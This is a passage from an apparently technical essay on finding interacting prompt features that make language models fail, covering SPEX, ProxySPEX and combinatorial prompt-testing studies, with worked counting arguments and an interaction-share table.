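An inspector can avoid choosing directions by treating each word or sentence in a prompt as a switch. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) hid random combinations of these parts and recorded how the output changed. For film reviews, the output was a model's score for positive sentiment. For questions about a text, it was how likely the model was to give its original answer. They then measured how much of the variation in output they could explain with a sum of terms that each involved a limited number of parts.

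| Task | Parts of the prompt | Single parts | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 84% | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 68% | 90% | – | – |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 38% | 63% | 77% | 84% |
| Questions about several articles | 32–63 sentences | 45% | 59% | – | – |
| Questions about a paragraph | 32–63 words | 29% | 53% | – | – |

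The dashes mark cases with too many terms to compute. The 63 percent is close to the most variation that any sum of single and pair terms can explain on those prompts. An inspector who changes at most two sentences at a time, and predicts the model's other outputs from those results, will therefore leave over a third of the variation unexplained. This is unsurprising because a model may have to combine up to three sentences to answer these questions. For film reviews, single and pair terms explain nearly all of the variation.

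Kang and colleagues report that most of the interactions they found involved fewer than five parts. But their method was set up to find groups of up to about five, so this result is weak evidence that larger groups are rare.

Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model got it wrong 92.1 percent of the time. One of the strongest interactions between words in the prompt involved the two appearances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which together pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle.

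Large interactions may be easier to find than their size suggests. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) examined the strongest interactions in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one part from one of these interactions, the smaller interaction that remained was also among the strongest more than 80 percent of the time. They used this pattern to build a search method that needs about a tenth as many queries as SPEX. Around 200 terms were enough to describe the output for one input. An inspector could likewise start with single words that matter and add others.

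This pattern probably comes partly from how Butler and colleagues measured it. Suppose a score rises by 50 points only when four particular words are all present. If each word is hidden half the time, any three of them are all present one time in eight, so showing the fourth raises the average score by $50/8 = 6.25$ points. A fault of the same size had a far smaller effect in the earlier model with four narrow bands. In their expansion, an effect that needs all four words also produces equally large terms for every smaller group of those words, so the smaller groups would show up even if none of them had any effect alone.

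The search works less well when many inputs interact but smaller subsets of them do not. Butler and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with ten separate five-way terms. REPID has the same difficulty with $x_1x_2x_3$. Hiding words also can't reveal a failure that depends on a phrase missing from the original prompt.

### Changing one or two prompt features at a time

Researchers systematically vary features of the prompt to look for failures beyond one piece of text. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested how three sales cues affect GPT-4o as a shopper: popularity with other buyers, endorsement by an authority, and scarcity. It tested all eight combinations of cues on six pairs of products. The results were consistent with the cues' effects adding together, but six pairs are too few to rule out moderate interactions.

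The effects of other cues are clearly not additive. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) used prompts containing hints about user traits such as race or gender. Two hints together changed the responses of three models by only about two-thirds of the sum of their separate effects, so adding the results of one-at-a-time tests would have overestimated the combined effect. Interactions can also make the combined effect larger than the sum. *TCARD* (2026), which presents a way to choose which combinations of prompt components to test, notes that one component can strengthen, weaken or cancel another.

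A test of several changes at once doesn't automatically show how many of them interact. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) varies output format, persona and urgency, with three settings each, in all 27 combinations. It measures the three-way interaction as

$$I = Y_{\text{actual}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_f + \Delta_p + \Delta_u),$$

where $Y$ is the outcome and each $\Delta$ is the effect of changing one factor alone. This also includes the interactions between pairs. If only format and urgency interact, $I$ is still nonzero, so an inspector would have to subtract the pair effects before concluding that all three factors matter together.

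The interactions that such tests miss also seem to be the least stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that small changes to a prompt's template affect high-order interactions most and low-order ones least. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) finds that the interactions two models share tend to be of lower order than the ones they don't share. A simple effect found with one template or model is therefore more likely than a complicated one to appear with another. But if a test with one template finds no complicated failure, a slightly different template might still produce one.

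### What carries over from tabular models

The counting arguments apply to prompts as they do to loans. Suppose a prompt has 20 features that can each be on or off, and the model fails only when four particular features are on. An inspector who tests every prompt with at most two features on will test 211 prompts and is certain to miss the failure. If the inspector tests 211 random combinations instead, the chance of missing it is $(15/16)^{211}$, or about one in a million. The rule of three also applies to random prompts, and the geometry of slices and flat sets is the same for activations as for any other list of numbers.

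A loan model has a fixed list of inputs, so an inspector can at least plot every one. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of the features a prompt could have, and testing 20 of them thoroughly does not show how the model responds to a twenty-first. An inspector can list the coordinates of activation space but doesn't know what they mean, and the work on BERT shows that even a random direction can look meaningful.

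The support is also much harder to measure for text. Hurley and colleagues could count the real cases near a slice because they had a table of cases and a sensible distance for each input. It is unclear how to measure a prompt's distance from the training data, and Janiak and colleagues' slices show no real activations except the three that define the plane. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* finds that natural and synthetic activations differ in how their length grows through the network. An inspector could instead use that difference to shade the parts of a slice that the network is unlikely to reach, but would first have to check how often this method marks real activations as synthetic.
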